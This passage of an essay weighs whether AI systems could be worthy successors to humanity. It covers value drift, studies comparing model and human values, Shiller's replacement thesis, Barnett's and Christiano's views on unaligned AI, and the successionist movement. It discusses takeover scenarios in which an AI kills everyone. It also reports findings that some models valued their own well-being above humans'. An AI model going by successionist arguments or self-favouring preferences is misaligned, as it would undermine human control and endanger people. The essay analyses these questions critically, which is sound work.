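Mowshowitz takes roughly this view, in Lantz's paraphrase. He thinks that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, after the initial shock, would see a lot of good in the modern world and would endorse most of its values on reflection. Hanson answers that we should separate our greater power from our values. The visitor would naturally like our houses and medicine, he says, but we have also abandoned his gods, stopped honouring family lineages, talked back to our elders, put romance before duty to family, and destroyed nature on a huge scale. Mowshowitz replies that much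 of what we dropped had been useful at the time. Someone who worshipped Apollo to get something in return might be content to stop when it no longer worked. Hanson says that people don't experience their attitudes to marriage, war or death as merely useful.

In another of the conversations, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that if Plato could spend ten years in the present, he would come to find it ordinary. He probably would, but he could get used to it without endorsing it, just as one of us might come to find slavery ordinary after ten years among slaveholders. To pass Carlsmith's test, Plato would have to change his mind because of what he had learned and thought through. We can't run the test, and slavery is an example that favors us, since we are confident that we are right about it. My guess is no better than anyone else's, but a mixed verdict seems most likely. Aristotle,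 for example, might give up slavery and still think that we neglect our duties as citizens.

Hanson's account of history makes the test harder for him. He says argument seldom changes values and people mostly go along with whatever their circumstances reward. If reasoning had turned the values of ancient Athens into ours, we could hope that we'd accept our descendants' values, however odd, once we fully understood them. Hanson gives up that hope. As Carlsmith reads him, he thinks the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should still follow their example and let the future go its own way. But if the Greeks would have been horrified even on reflection, their own values gave them good reason to interfere.

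Carlsmith's argument is a little hasty here, because reason could approve of a change it didn't cause. Suppose slavery had ended only because it became unprofitable. Aristotle might still agree, after enough thought, that ending it was right. Hanson can therefore deny that reason drives values without claiming that the Greeks would reject the result. But their agreement would then be luck, and one lucky result is a poor reason to trust the next fifty generations, or the next fifty versions of an AI.

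### How much has really changed?

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that human values have changed as much as Hanson says. In Lantz's paraphrase of their conversation, she says that instrumental values, which people hold for the sake of something else, change a lot, but that a core of values, such as wanting to experience happiness, has hardly changed. For example, she is happy for her tastes in food to change as long as she still gets to eat food she likes.

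Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people can't reliably tell which of their values are core. For example, they may not know whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. He then describes a ladder of abstraction, on which you might accept losing a song if people still liked hip hop, losing hip hop if they still liked music, or even losing music if they had some other difficult and expressive art. It bothers him that no principle determines where to stop. Grace answers that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value, wherever it is on the ladder.

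How much our values drift depends on which rung of the ladder we use to describe them. We have lost nearly everything people sang in 1500, but we haven't lost music. A fair comparison of AI and human descendants therefore uses the same rung for both. It is easy to make AI seem further from us by describing our descendants from a high rung ("they will still love music") and AI from a low one ("it won't love *our* music"). AI and remote human descendants may both fail on a low rung, but on a high one, an AI that made elaborate art could pass alongside them, even if its art were unlike anything we know.

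Some artificial successors would fail by any standard Grace could accept. She imagines a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows, and says it would lack whatever she cares about, even though she isn't sure what that is. Her confidence seems reasonable, because people can recognise that an outcome is empty before they have a theory of their own values.

### Bodies, brains and training data

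Hanson tells Aaronson that pessimists about AI must believe both that its values would drift out of acceptable bounds and that some core would keep human descendants' values within those bounds, whatever technologies and cultures the descendants adopted. The obvious candidate for that core is biology.

A reader of Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out that histories focused on cultural conflict leave out what people share, such as a child's laughter, stories, spring sunshine on the skin or a good meal. The reader adds that children turn out well only because their brains constrain what they learn, so raising an AI without such a brain "like a child" might not work.

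Shared circumstances may matter as much as shared brains for preserving our values. Creatures who have bodies, raise helpless young, depend on neighbours and die will find affection, loyalty and mourning useful in almost any culture. AI systems that could copy themselves and restore themselves from backups might have no use for them.

The counter-argument is that developers train AI on human culture. Hanson says that ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars* because people made it care, and Grace replies that it can briefly pretend to. Hanson thinks humans start by pretending too, since adults pressure children to act as if they had the right values, and eventually the children have them. Another reader of Grace's post defends the comparison because imitation already seems to work in language models, and adds that imitation stays anchored to human values while humans are a large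 part of the economy. This is a reason for optimism about the near future, but a weaker one for optimism about AI successors, since humans may no longer be a large part of the economy in a world that AI runs.

Biology has a similar weakness, because it limits changes in values only among descendants who keep their human biology. The argument favours ordinary descendants over AI, but people who could edit their own brains might remove the constraints within a few generations. Uploads would begin with human values, which is a large advantage over an AI whose makers have to put values into it, but uploads could edit themselves even more easily than biological people could.

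### How human are the values of current models?

Hanson and Grace argued about ChatGPT mostly from their impressions of it, but researchers have since compared models with people directly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice to write 15,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do. Each option expressed a different one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, security, power and tradition. They gave the questions to ten leading models, five American and five Chinese, and samples of the questions to 47 people born in the United States.

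On average, models and people favoured the values in almost exactly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from 0.98 down to −0.79, so some people had nearly opposite priorities. By this measure, a current model is much closer to the average American in the study than some of those Americans are to each other.

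Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and scored the models on the same ten values as about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. On these scores, most models were further from even the most similar country than the two least similar countries were from each other. Many models' answers also varied less than those of any country's population.

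The two results are compatible. A correlation reflects how values rank but doesn't measure how strongly anyone holds them, and Huang and colleagues also found that models gave higher scores than people did. Zhang and colleagues measured distance, and about 92% of the gap they found came from a shift in the models' average position. So the models rank values much as people do, but they exaggerate the ranking and vary much less around it. The lack of variety might be the more serious problem in a successor, because if AI systems all shared one set of priorities, none of them would object when those priorities were wrong.

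Similar verdicts can also rest on different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and models 500 short moral cases. The three strongest models matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when asked why an act was wrong (because it did harm, say, or broke a promise), people and models chose reasons that overlapped by only 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement can be falsely reassuring. That is fair, but the overlap between one person and another was only 0.42, so most of the disagreement about reasons also exists among people. The leading models were again unusual in how much they agreed with each other, with an overlap of 0.69.

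Some differences are stranger. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that several open models rated acts as morally worse when their descriptions had worse grammar, but closed models did not. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which larger models had more coherent preferences, but in some contexts valued their own well-being above that of humans and weighed human lives differently by region. Those preferences may not be very stable either. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) repeated tests of this kind with fifty outcomes and five deployment contexts, and reports that context changes the models' preferences.

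AI starts with values closer to ours than one would expect from talk of alien minds, but these findings are much weaker evidence about the values it would end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about what AI will want long after training, when it is powerful enough to act as it likes, and a questionnaire can't test it under those conditions. Huang and colleagues found that even under ordinary conditions, the values models professed predicted their choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people.

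### The fragility of value

Values close to human ones might not be enough for a good future. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile because it has several dimensions, and losing even one of the crucial ones would ruin the future. For instance, a civilisation without boredom might replay a single excellent experience for ever. A future without consciousness would also be ruined.

Carlsmith finds the best support for this in a version of Goodhart's law, which is about pursuing a measure instead of the thing it measures. Two goals can lead to the same actions in familiar cases but different actions in extreme ones. A school that tries moderately hard to raise its exam marks will probably teach its pupils more, but one that would do anything to raise them will steal the exam papers. A powerful AI with nearly human values would pursue its goals as relentlessly as the second school. It would search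 an enormous range of possible worlds for the one that scored highest by its own standard, and we would have little reason to expect that world to score well by ours.

Carlsmith worries that this reasoning applies to people too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would destroy nearly all value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, read the same blogs and agree about most practical matters. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life. If small differences in values are always disastrous, people can't trust each other with the future, or even trust themselves after a book has changed their minds.

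Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip-maker. But if he is right, something must stop small differences between humans from being fatal, and it might also stop small differences between humans and AI from being fatal. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific changes, each of which removes something central. A successor that cared slightly less about privacy than we do would be a different case.

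Much also depends on whether anyone optimises so hard. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that alien motives are a real problem in systems that push the long-term future towards a goal of their own, and that developers don't have to build such systems. His argument helps more with making AI safe to use than with succession, because an AI that reliably did as humans asked would leave humans in control and so wouldn't be a successor.

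### A simple model of drift

A simple calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose that each human generation keeps 90% of the previous generation's values, and that an AI starts with only 30% of ours. After *n* generations, humans would keep 0.9ⁿ of today's values, which is 35% after 10 generations and 0.5% after 50.

If the AI's values never drift, human descendants share more of our values for the first 11 generations, or roughly 300 years, and the AI shares more after that. If the AI's values drift at the human rate, the AI shares 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ of our values after n generations. That is always 30% of the human figure, so human descendants share more, although after 50 generations both share less than 1%.

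We can add a floor *f*, a share of our values that human nature permanently preserves. Only the rest decays, so the human figure becomes *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.9ⁿ.

| Generations | Humans, no floor | Humans, 20% floor | Humans, 40% floor | AI, no drift | AI, same drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% | 94% | 30% | 27% |
| 10 | 35% | 48% | 61% | 30% | 10% |
| 20 | 12% | 30% | 47% | 30% | 4% |
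| 50 | 0.5% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.2% |

With a 20% floor, the stable AI overtakes human descendants after about 20 generations instead of 11, and with a 40% floor it never does. The long-run outcome depends only on whether the floor is higher than what the AI keeps, not on how fast humans drift. Grace and Hanson in effect disagree about how high the floor is. She thinks human values have a substantial core, and he thinks culture can change almost anything.

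AI might also have a floor, if human culture had shaped it so deeply that it never lost some of our values. If the floors were 20% for humans and 10% for AI, and AI otherwise drifted at the human rate, it would end up keeping half as much of our values as human descendants would, rather than the almost nothing it would keep without a floor.

The model measures drift per generation, so it doesn't account for how quickly generations pass. If an AI generation lasted one year and a human generation 25, then after 25 years humans would have gone through one generation and kept 90%, while the drifting AI would have gone through 25 and kept about 2%. That difference matters to people who expect to be alive in 25 years. Hanson says that calendar time shouldn't matter, and perhaps it shouldn't for judging the distant future.

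Fragility changes the figures more drastically. Suppose a good future needs five particular values, and each survives independently with the probability in the table. With no floor, human descendants have a 59% chance of keeping all five after one generation, but only 0.5% after ten. The stable AI's chance is 0.2% throughout, so human descendants start far ahead but do nearly as badly within a few centuries. If human nature protects those five values, however, their chance stays at 100%, so which values the floor includes can matter more than how high it is.

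Finally, the model counts every change as a loss, including the abolition of slavery. If people would endorse half of each generation's changes on reflection, the real loss is 5% per generation, and the stable AI needs 23 generations to catch up even without a floor. The AI's missing 70% needs the same correction, since we might be better off without some of those values. But an AI whose values never drifted would also never improve, so one built in ancient Athens with 30% of Aristotle's values might still defend slavery today.

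## If origin does not matter, what makes a successor good or bad?

How closely a successor's values match ours is at best a rough guide to how good its world would be, because it could keep all our values and still be miserable, or drop half of them and flourish. Many philosophers would instead judge it impartially, giving no extra weight to anyone for being related or similar to the judge. On this view, the successor should be judged by whether it has experiences, whether they are good, and how it treats everyone else, not by who built it or whether it runs on neurons or silicon.

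### Shiller's argument for replacing humanity

The philosopher Derek Shiller extends this view in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). According to his Artificial Replacement Thesis, once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in any morally relevant way they choose. These minds could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and have free will in whatever sense humans have it. He also assumes that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out human faults, which he sees no need to pass on. We grow frail, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether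 or not they made anyone happy.

His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make future generations much better off whenever this would require comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who those future people are. The last clause addresses the non-identity problem. Large policies affect who meets whom and when couples have children, so after a century or so, different people exist than would have otherwise. If a government squanders the world's resources, the people born into the ruined world can't say that a thriftier policy would have made them better off, because they would never have been born.

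Most people think it is wrong to squander the resources anyway. Shiller turns this reaction into a companion principle, which forbids us to benefit ourselves when doing so would harm future generations far more. He argues that anyone who accepts this ban on harming should accept the duty to benefit too. When our choices determine which people will exist, they can't make any particular future person worse off. We can only choose between one population with more well-being and a different one with less, and a rule against choosing less is hard to distinguish from a rule in favour of choosing more. He adds that most policies with large effects do some harm in the far future, so if only the harms counted, we could adopt hardly any policy.

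One could distinguish harming from benefiting by comparing each outcome with what would happen by default. Shiller replies in a footnote that there may be no default when the future depends so heavily on our choice. That seems right for a choice this large.

The argument extends Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which is that people who can choose among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the principle seems to favour the artificial child. Shiller relies on his own principle instead because it also covers all the generations that follow, and he thinks a lasting utopia gives us a stronger reason to act than one happier child.

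He says this doesn't justify forcing the change on people who don't want it, or require anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would end because people had artificial children instead of biological ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He doesn't say whether we would have a duty to do this. He calls it "the good and decent thing", and allows that a right to reproductive freedom may entitle people to have natural children anyway.

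These limits separate Shiller's proposal from an AI takeover, but they also make the thesis harder to defend. The principle requires only comparatively small sacrifices, and many people would regard never having human grandchildren as an enormous one. Shiller says replacement "will not harm us too much", but he doesn't try to measure the harm. If he replied that the benefits are so large that any harm to the living is small by comparison, his principle would no longer rule out painful ways of ending humanity.

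### Imperfection, improvement and variety

The first of three objections Shiller considers is that human imperfections make life deeper, because an achievement means little without the risk of failure. He grants that lives may need obstacles, but says the successors' designers could include them. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and notes that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will enjoy being solvent later.

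Another objection is that we could improve ourselves rather than let something else replace us. Shiller expects building good lives from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that did not evolve to be easy to fix. Even perfected humans would need food and a great deal of land, which artificial creatures might not.

Finally, humans might be worth keeping for the sake of variety, as pandas are. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, who have been very bad for the variety of other species. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more diverse, and that a small number of humans could remain in their own communities without violating the spirit of his proposal.

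That last concession weakens the thesis more than he seems to notice. If a few human communities could survive, his argument supports giving most of the world's resources to artificial creatures, which is still a large demand, but it doesn't support extinction.

Shiller himself identifies three places where a sceptic can resist:

- Artificial minds may be impossible, or we may never be able to tell whether we have created one.
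- Something about human beings may be valuable and irreplaceable.
- We may owe very little to future generations.

He calls the first position very reasonable, especially the doubt about whether we could tell, but points out that it leaves the moral question open. Someone who relies on it may have to reconsider if the science of consciousness improves. On the second, naturalness is the only thing he can think of that artificial creatures would lack by definition, and he finds it ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue. He considers the third position extreme.

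Shiller's second assumption also looks weaker than he allows. He imagined designers who deliberately choose a creature's traits, but today's developers train AI systems and then find out what they are like. It is easy to accept that creatures with wonderful lives and no vices would make good successors, but much harder to say whether the systems companies are likely to build would be anything like them.

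### How an AI takeover differs from an asteroid

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett asks what a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, should think of a civilisation of unaligned AIs. An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or humanity wanted it to have. Total utilitarians don't care whether the satisfied preferences are human. They have a reason to prefer aligned AI only if it would lead to more conscious beings, or happier ones, and Barnett thinks there are arguments on both sides.

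Barnett doubts that alignment makes AI more likely to be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved more than once, since many people believe that octopuses have it, and our last common ancestor with them was a simple worm over 500 million years ago. Most scientific theories explain consciousness in terms of kinds of information processing that AI could share with animals. Aligned and unaligned systems would also learn from much the same human data. Even an AI that made nothing but paperclips might enjoy making them, and Barnett doesn't think its desire for a paperclip is clearly less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch.

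He also doubts that humans would fill the universe with happy beings if they kept control. People seldom create conscious beings for those beings' own sake, and when they create them on a large scale, it is mostly for food. Most people would rather preserve wild habitats than intervene to help the animals that suffer there. Barnett expects humans with aligned AI to spend their resources mainly on themselves. Whether their AI workers were conscious would then depend on whether conscious or non-conscious workers were cheaper to run, and the same might be true under unaligned AI.

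In another post, he applies this to the case for slowing AI down. Nick Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument is that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs a long delay in technological progress, because extinction would lose an immense future. The argument applies to an asteroid that wipes out all complex life, since nobody would be left to build anything. An AI takeover would still leave a civilisation, which might spread across the galaxy. The loss would be the difference in value between a human future and an AI one, which might be large, small or negative. Barnett concludes that people who use Bostrom's argument to justify delaying AI are usually assuming that human beings matter more. Whether that assumption is a mistake depends on whether loyalty to one's species can be reasonable.

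Barnett says it would be terrible if an AI takeover killed everyone now alive, though not far worse than their dying of old age over several decades, as they otherwise would. That comparison leaves out the years people would lose. A five-year-old killed by an AI would lose most of a lifetime, as would hundreds of millions of others.

An AI takeover could be much better or much worse than an asteroid impact, depending on what the AI was like. A reader of an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that if other valuable life could arise in our part of the universe, an expanding AI with no value of its own would be much worse than a nuclear war that ended humanity. An asteroid would destroy only one planet's civilisation, while an AI that spread from star to star could also take the place of every civilisation that might have developed there.

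### By-products and deliberate effort

In the comments under Barnett's post, a reader who works on AI risk objected that Barnett looked for value mainly in economic consumption, which for him includes any satisfaction of an agent's preferences. The reader expected most future beings to come from agents who deliberately set out to create good lives. A computer that runs a factory might happen to have a few pleasant experiences, but a computer of the same size built to have the best possible experiences would have far more of them.

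If that is right, people who deliberately pursue the good could create most of the value in the universe with even a small share of its resources, so it wouldn't matter much that most humans are selfish or that most AI systems might be. The better successor would be the one that gave more resources to altruists who had thought carefully. The reader expected thoughtful humans to converge on moral views fairly close to the reader's own, but expected less convergence from AI systems because current training would give them messy and specific goals.

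Barnett replied that selfish happiness counts too, because an AI that gives itself intense pleasure adds as much well-being as one that gives the same pleasure to somebody else. That is true on a utilitarian view, but it helps his case only if AI systems want to have experiences. The reader thought AI systems would more likely want certain outcomes in the world, and an AI that wanted more paperclips would have no particular reason to enjoy them.

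Another reader offered a simple model. Suppose a million sets of values are compatible with human moral concepts, humans hold a thousand of them, and yours is one of those thousand. If humans keep control and each of their sets has equal influence, yours has a thousandth of the total. An unaligned AI population might also hold a thousand sets, but if these are a random sample from the million, yours has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them, so its expected share of influence is one millionth.

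Barnett asked whether the same reasoning would apply to the next human generation, whose values we don't know either, and noted that utilitarianism hardly existed five hundred years ago. The reader answered that we share far more background with future humans than with AI, so their values should resemble ours more. Both points are fair, but the conclusion depends on treating AI values as a random sample. AI systems learn from human writing, and current ones rank basic values much as people do, so a random draw makes their values look more alien than they probably are. The model does show that a utilitarian can reasonably prefer human control without any special fondness for humans, as long as utilitarian values are more likely to survive under it.

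### Deserving sympathy and deserving power

Christiano's 2018 essay, the starting point for *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, separates two properties that people often confuse. The first is being a moral patient, meaning that an AI's suffering matters for its own sake. The second is having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. A tyrant who can feel pain has the first without the second. Christiano thinks the long-run future depends mostly on the second, because an AI in control would arrange everything else according to its preferences. He fears that compassionate people will argue, correctly, that we should care about the welfare of AI systems, and then slide into being happy with whatever those systems choose to do.

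Nate Soares makes the same distinction with a parable in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Humans travelling among the stars meet the drones of an Ant Queen who wants to kill them and take their resources. The humans ask whether the queen is sentient. She is, but the drones can't see why that should make her care about other sentient beings. Humans who wish the queen well do so because of their own values, and this doesn't make her care about them.

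Soares says he would be delighted by a future full of strange minds having fun in ways he could barely understand, but he expects unaligned AI to produce something much bleaker. In a second parable, an AI kills everybody and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which roughly human-shaped figures perform endless, intricate dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. No two shows are alike, but nobody is there to watch them, and the AI never had any feelings. Soares says he is stating his position rather than arguing for it. Still, the parable shows why complexity and intelligence can't be enough to make a successor good, since the puppet shows are complex and took great intelligence to create.

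Impartiality may itself be a human value. Soares wants everyone to enjoy whatever ice cream they like, and he regards that wish as just as much a human value as his own taste for vanilla. If he is right, a successor might not inherit impartiality, and we can't assume that an AI will adopt it merely because it is broad and generous. But the history of human ethics gives some reason to think that intelligent beings can be persuaded to widen their concern, and an AI that learned from us would at least have encountered the arguments.

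Christiano agrees that AI could turn out badly, and thinks the common comparison of AI to children makes people too optimistic. We also create corporations, and he finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing its own strange version of maximising profit. But he disagrees with colleagues who think no unaligned AI could be acceptable. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI.

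Christiano gives an admittedly impractical example. Suppose we simulated the Earth and let evolution run until it produced a civilisation a little less mature than ours, then showed its members the real world and gave them control. Nobody would have aligned these people with us, but they would have evolved much as we did. To exclude cruel civilisations, we could first test whether each one, if placed in our position, would do the same for another civilisation. Christiano finds this attractive partly because of the golden rule, since we would want such treatment if we were in the simulation.

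Readers reasonably objected that if we approve of the simulated civilisation because it is kind, we approve of it for sharing one of our deepest values. In that case it isn't wholly unaligned, and "good successor" just means "aligned in the ways that matter most". Christiano could accept this and still have a useful point, because such a successor might share our kindness but hardly any of our tastes, customs or plans. At the time, he guessed that unaligned AI would make up for about 25% of the expected value we would lose by not aligning it, but said that further thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%.

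### How much depends on consciousness

Nearly every disagreement so far depends on whether anyone in the successor's world would be conscious. Suppose the world's resources could support either 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 1, or 100 billion AI systems, each with a welfare of 1.5 if conscious and 0 if not. The probability that all the AI systems are conscious is *p*; otherwise, none are. A world without conscious beings has a value of 0.

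| What we count | Human future | AI future (expected) | AI future is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10 billion | 150 billion × *p* | *p* is above about 7% |
| Average welfare | 1 | 1.5 × *p* | *p* is above about 67% |
| Effects on people who exist anyway | No change | No gain, and a loss if anyone harms them | Never, on these figures |

The first threshold is 10 divided by 150, or about 7%, and the second is 1 divided by 1.5, or about 67%. If *p* is between them, the AI future is better by total welfare and the human future is better by average welfare, so people who agree entirely about the AI systems could still disagree about the succession.

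Judged by expected total welfare, the AI future is better at a *p* of 8%, even though there is a 92% chance that nobody would ever experience anything again. With a trillion AI systems instead of 100 billion, the threshold would fall to about 0.7%. Some total utilitarians would accept these results, but many people will see them as a reason to distrust expected totals when the stakes are so high.

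Average welfare isn't a safe alternative. Suppose *p* were the share of AI systems that are conscious, rather than the chance that all of them are. The expected total would stay the same, but the average among conscious beings would be 1.5 however small the share. If one system in a million were conscious, judging by the average would mean we had to prefer 100,000 contented AI systems to 10 billion humans.

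People who count only effects on those who exist anyway avoid both results. They see no gain in creating AI systems that fare well, and no loss if possible future humans are never born. If humanity dwindled as Shiller proposes, they would ask only how the living felt about it. If an AI killed everyone, they would call it a catastrophe whatever the AI did next. Barnett points out that living people could benefit greatly from AI through wealth and medicine. Those benefits are reasons for them to want powerful AI, but not to want it as a successor. Barnett also cites models by the economist Chad Jones in which, on one common assumption about how much people value extra consumption, even a one-in-three risk of extinction could be worth taking. On other assumptions, people should accept much less risk unless AI also makes them live longer.

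The figures also hold only if conscious AI systems would be happy. Pain guides animals' behaviour, and an AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain if this made them more efficient. Suppose that *p* is 50% and that conscious AI systems might have a welfare of −1.5 instead of 1.5. Judged by total welfare, the AI future is then better only if the chance that they suffer is below about 43%.

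Some impartial views don't make consciousness decisive. Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead of pleasant experiences, and Barnett notes that they might count the preferences of an unconscious AI. On that view, the AI behind the puppet shows would have produced a very good outcome because its preferences were fully satisfied, a conclusion most people will find hard to believe.

### What we know about *p*

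The neuroscientist Anil Seth would choose a low value for *p*. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it. He concludes that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, though conscious AI would be more plausible if developers made systems more like brains or living things.

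One reason to doubt machine consciousness is that AI systems are not autopoietic, meaning they don't build and maintain themselves as living things do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doesn't see why consciousness should require autopoiesis, and in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* he describes how a standard AI system could be minimally autopoietic. If so, developers could deliberately raise or lower *p* through what they choose to build.

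An AI system's statement that it is or isn't conscious is not good evidence either way. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) describes opposite pressures on what these systems tell us. Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious win sympathy and resources from users, so they tend to spread. Companies, meanwhile, want their products to seem harmless and often instruct chatbots to deny being conscious. Christiano warned that developers will also be able to optimise AI systems to seem sympathetic. An automated PepsiCo might then seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted it would look like a monster.

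A high *p* would also make the period before any succession harder to manage. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult both to avoid mistreating them and to prevent unaligned systems from threatening humanity. Tests and restrictions that make sense for a dangerous tool may be harder to justify when they apply to someone who can suffer.

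### Waiting, and keeping some humans

The comparison between 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems leaves out at least two other choices. One is to share the resources. If humans kept 1% of them, there would be 100 million humans and 99 billion AI systems. The total population would be less than 1% smaller than if the AI systems had all the resources, and the humans would still have experiences if the AI systems turned out not to be conscious. Sharing gives up little to guard against that possibility, and it suits Shiller's proposal better than extinction does.

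The other choice is to wait. Christiano prefers aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that would probably be good, because people who keep control can think for longer and hand over the universe later if that seems right. Barnett objects that keeping this option open is valuable only if humans would use it well.

In the example, each side relies on an assumption about what humans would do after waiting. Suppose humans wait until they know whether the AI systems are conscious and, if they are, give them the resources with probability *r*. The expected total is then 10 + 140*pr* billion, compared with 150*p* billion for giving up control at once. If *p* is 50%, waiting is better only if *r* is above about 93%. That is a high probability to expect when people like being in charge, so the example supports Barnett.

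But suppose that humans who had thought for longer would create AI systems with ten times the welfare, because they would design them for good lives instead of taking whatever training produced. Waiting is then better if *r* is above about 9%. So the value of waiting depends heavily on the dispute about by-products and deliberate effort. If an unaligned AI would also set out to create excellent lives, this advantage of waiting disappears.

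### The worthy successor

For Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel visited people who already want to choose humanity's successor. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Samuel calls the wider movement AI successionism. Its members regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it is wrong to hold AI back or even to align it with human values.

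According to Vox's report of his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. In his view, a worthy successor must be able to have experiences and be a source of moral value. It must also be able to spread consciousness much further than humans can, and to produce kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine. If it does both, he sees no reason to insist that humanity remain the carrier.

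The first condition is harder to apply in practice because nobody knows how to check it. The second seems to add little to the total utilitarian view except a preference for unfamiliar kinds of value. Neither condition concerns how the successor would treat people who are already alive. An AI could satisfy both and still kill everyone, so the standard needs at least a third condition to identify a "worthy" successor.

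At least one person at the symposium wasn't applying Faggella's standard. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AI systems had trained on human text and so the human spirit would live on. This view requires only that human culture be preserved, which a library could also do. AI systems that preserved it would still fail Faggella's standard if they weren't conscious.

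Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a related movement with a different criterion. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems, and says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". An impartial judge can agree that biology deserves no special allegiance without sharing Verdon's faith. Intelligence helps achieve goals, including terrible ones, and we have no reason to welcome something just because the universe tends towards it, since the universe also tends towards burnt-out stars.

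Successionists needn't want to maximise any single quantity. A reader of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* illustrated this by saying they would love one magnificent, improved forest to exist and would happily let it replace some poorer forests, but not every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. People with that attitude towards minds would welcome some artificial successors and still want humans to continue.

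The label can also hide disagreements. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many influential technologists reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as they are extensions of the technologists themselves. These technologists hope that aligned AI will let them merge with machines or upload their minds. An impartial judge would find this preference odd, since a stranger's happiness in a computer is worth as much as a technologist's.

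Elon Musk told Larry Page in 2015 that he was pro-human, but his position has since become less clear. In October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has little left to do.) Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace humans. Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to the bootloader afterwards, so the post is compatible with humans surviving.

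### Does successionism spread because it is comforting?

Kulveit explains the movement's growth in a way that doesn't depend on whether its claims are true. He treats ideas as varying and competing for people's attention, and thinks some succeed because they relieve the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Many people who build AI know the argument that it might destroy humanity, but nearly all want to see themselves as good. It is also sad to think that machines will make human achievements obsolete, and confusing for anyone who has learned to expect technology to improve life.

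Successionism removes all these discomforts at once. If AI is our worthy heir, the people who build it are heroes on the right side of history, and the future will be good. Kulveit thinks the ingredients for this view already existed, including contempt for human beings, the campaign against speciesism, Moravec's picture of machines as our children, and the belief that progress is inevitable. He hopes that people who understand this process will be more suspicious when they feel drawn to an idea that makes them the hero.

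The account is plausible, and the guest list in New York fits it, since he expects the pressure to be greatest among people close to AI development. But the guest list would look much the same if successionists were more likely to take jobs in AI, or if people who understood the technology took its moral claims more seriously. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know whether people adopted the view before or after they began building AI.

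Even if Kulveit is right about the cause, successionism could still be true, since people can believe a true thing because it comforts them. The fact that many clever people at AI companies accept succession might otherwise be some evidence for it, but it is much weaker evidence if they would have been drawn to the idea whether or not it was true. Kulveit's account doesn't weaken Shiller's argument in this way, because anyone can examine its premises without knowing how Shiller came to hold them.

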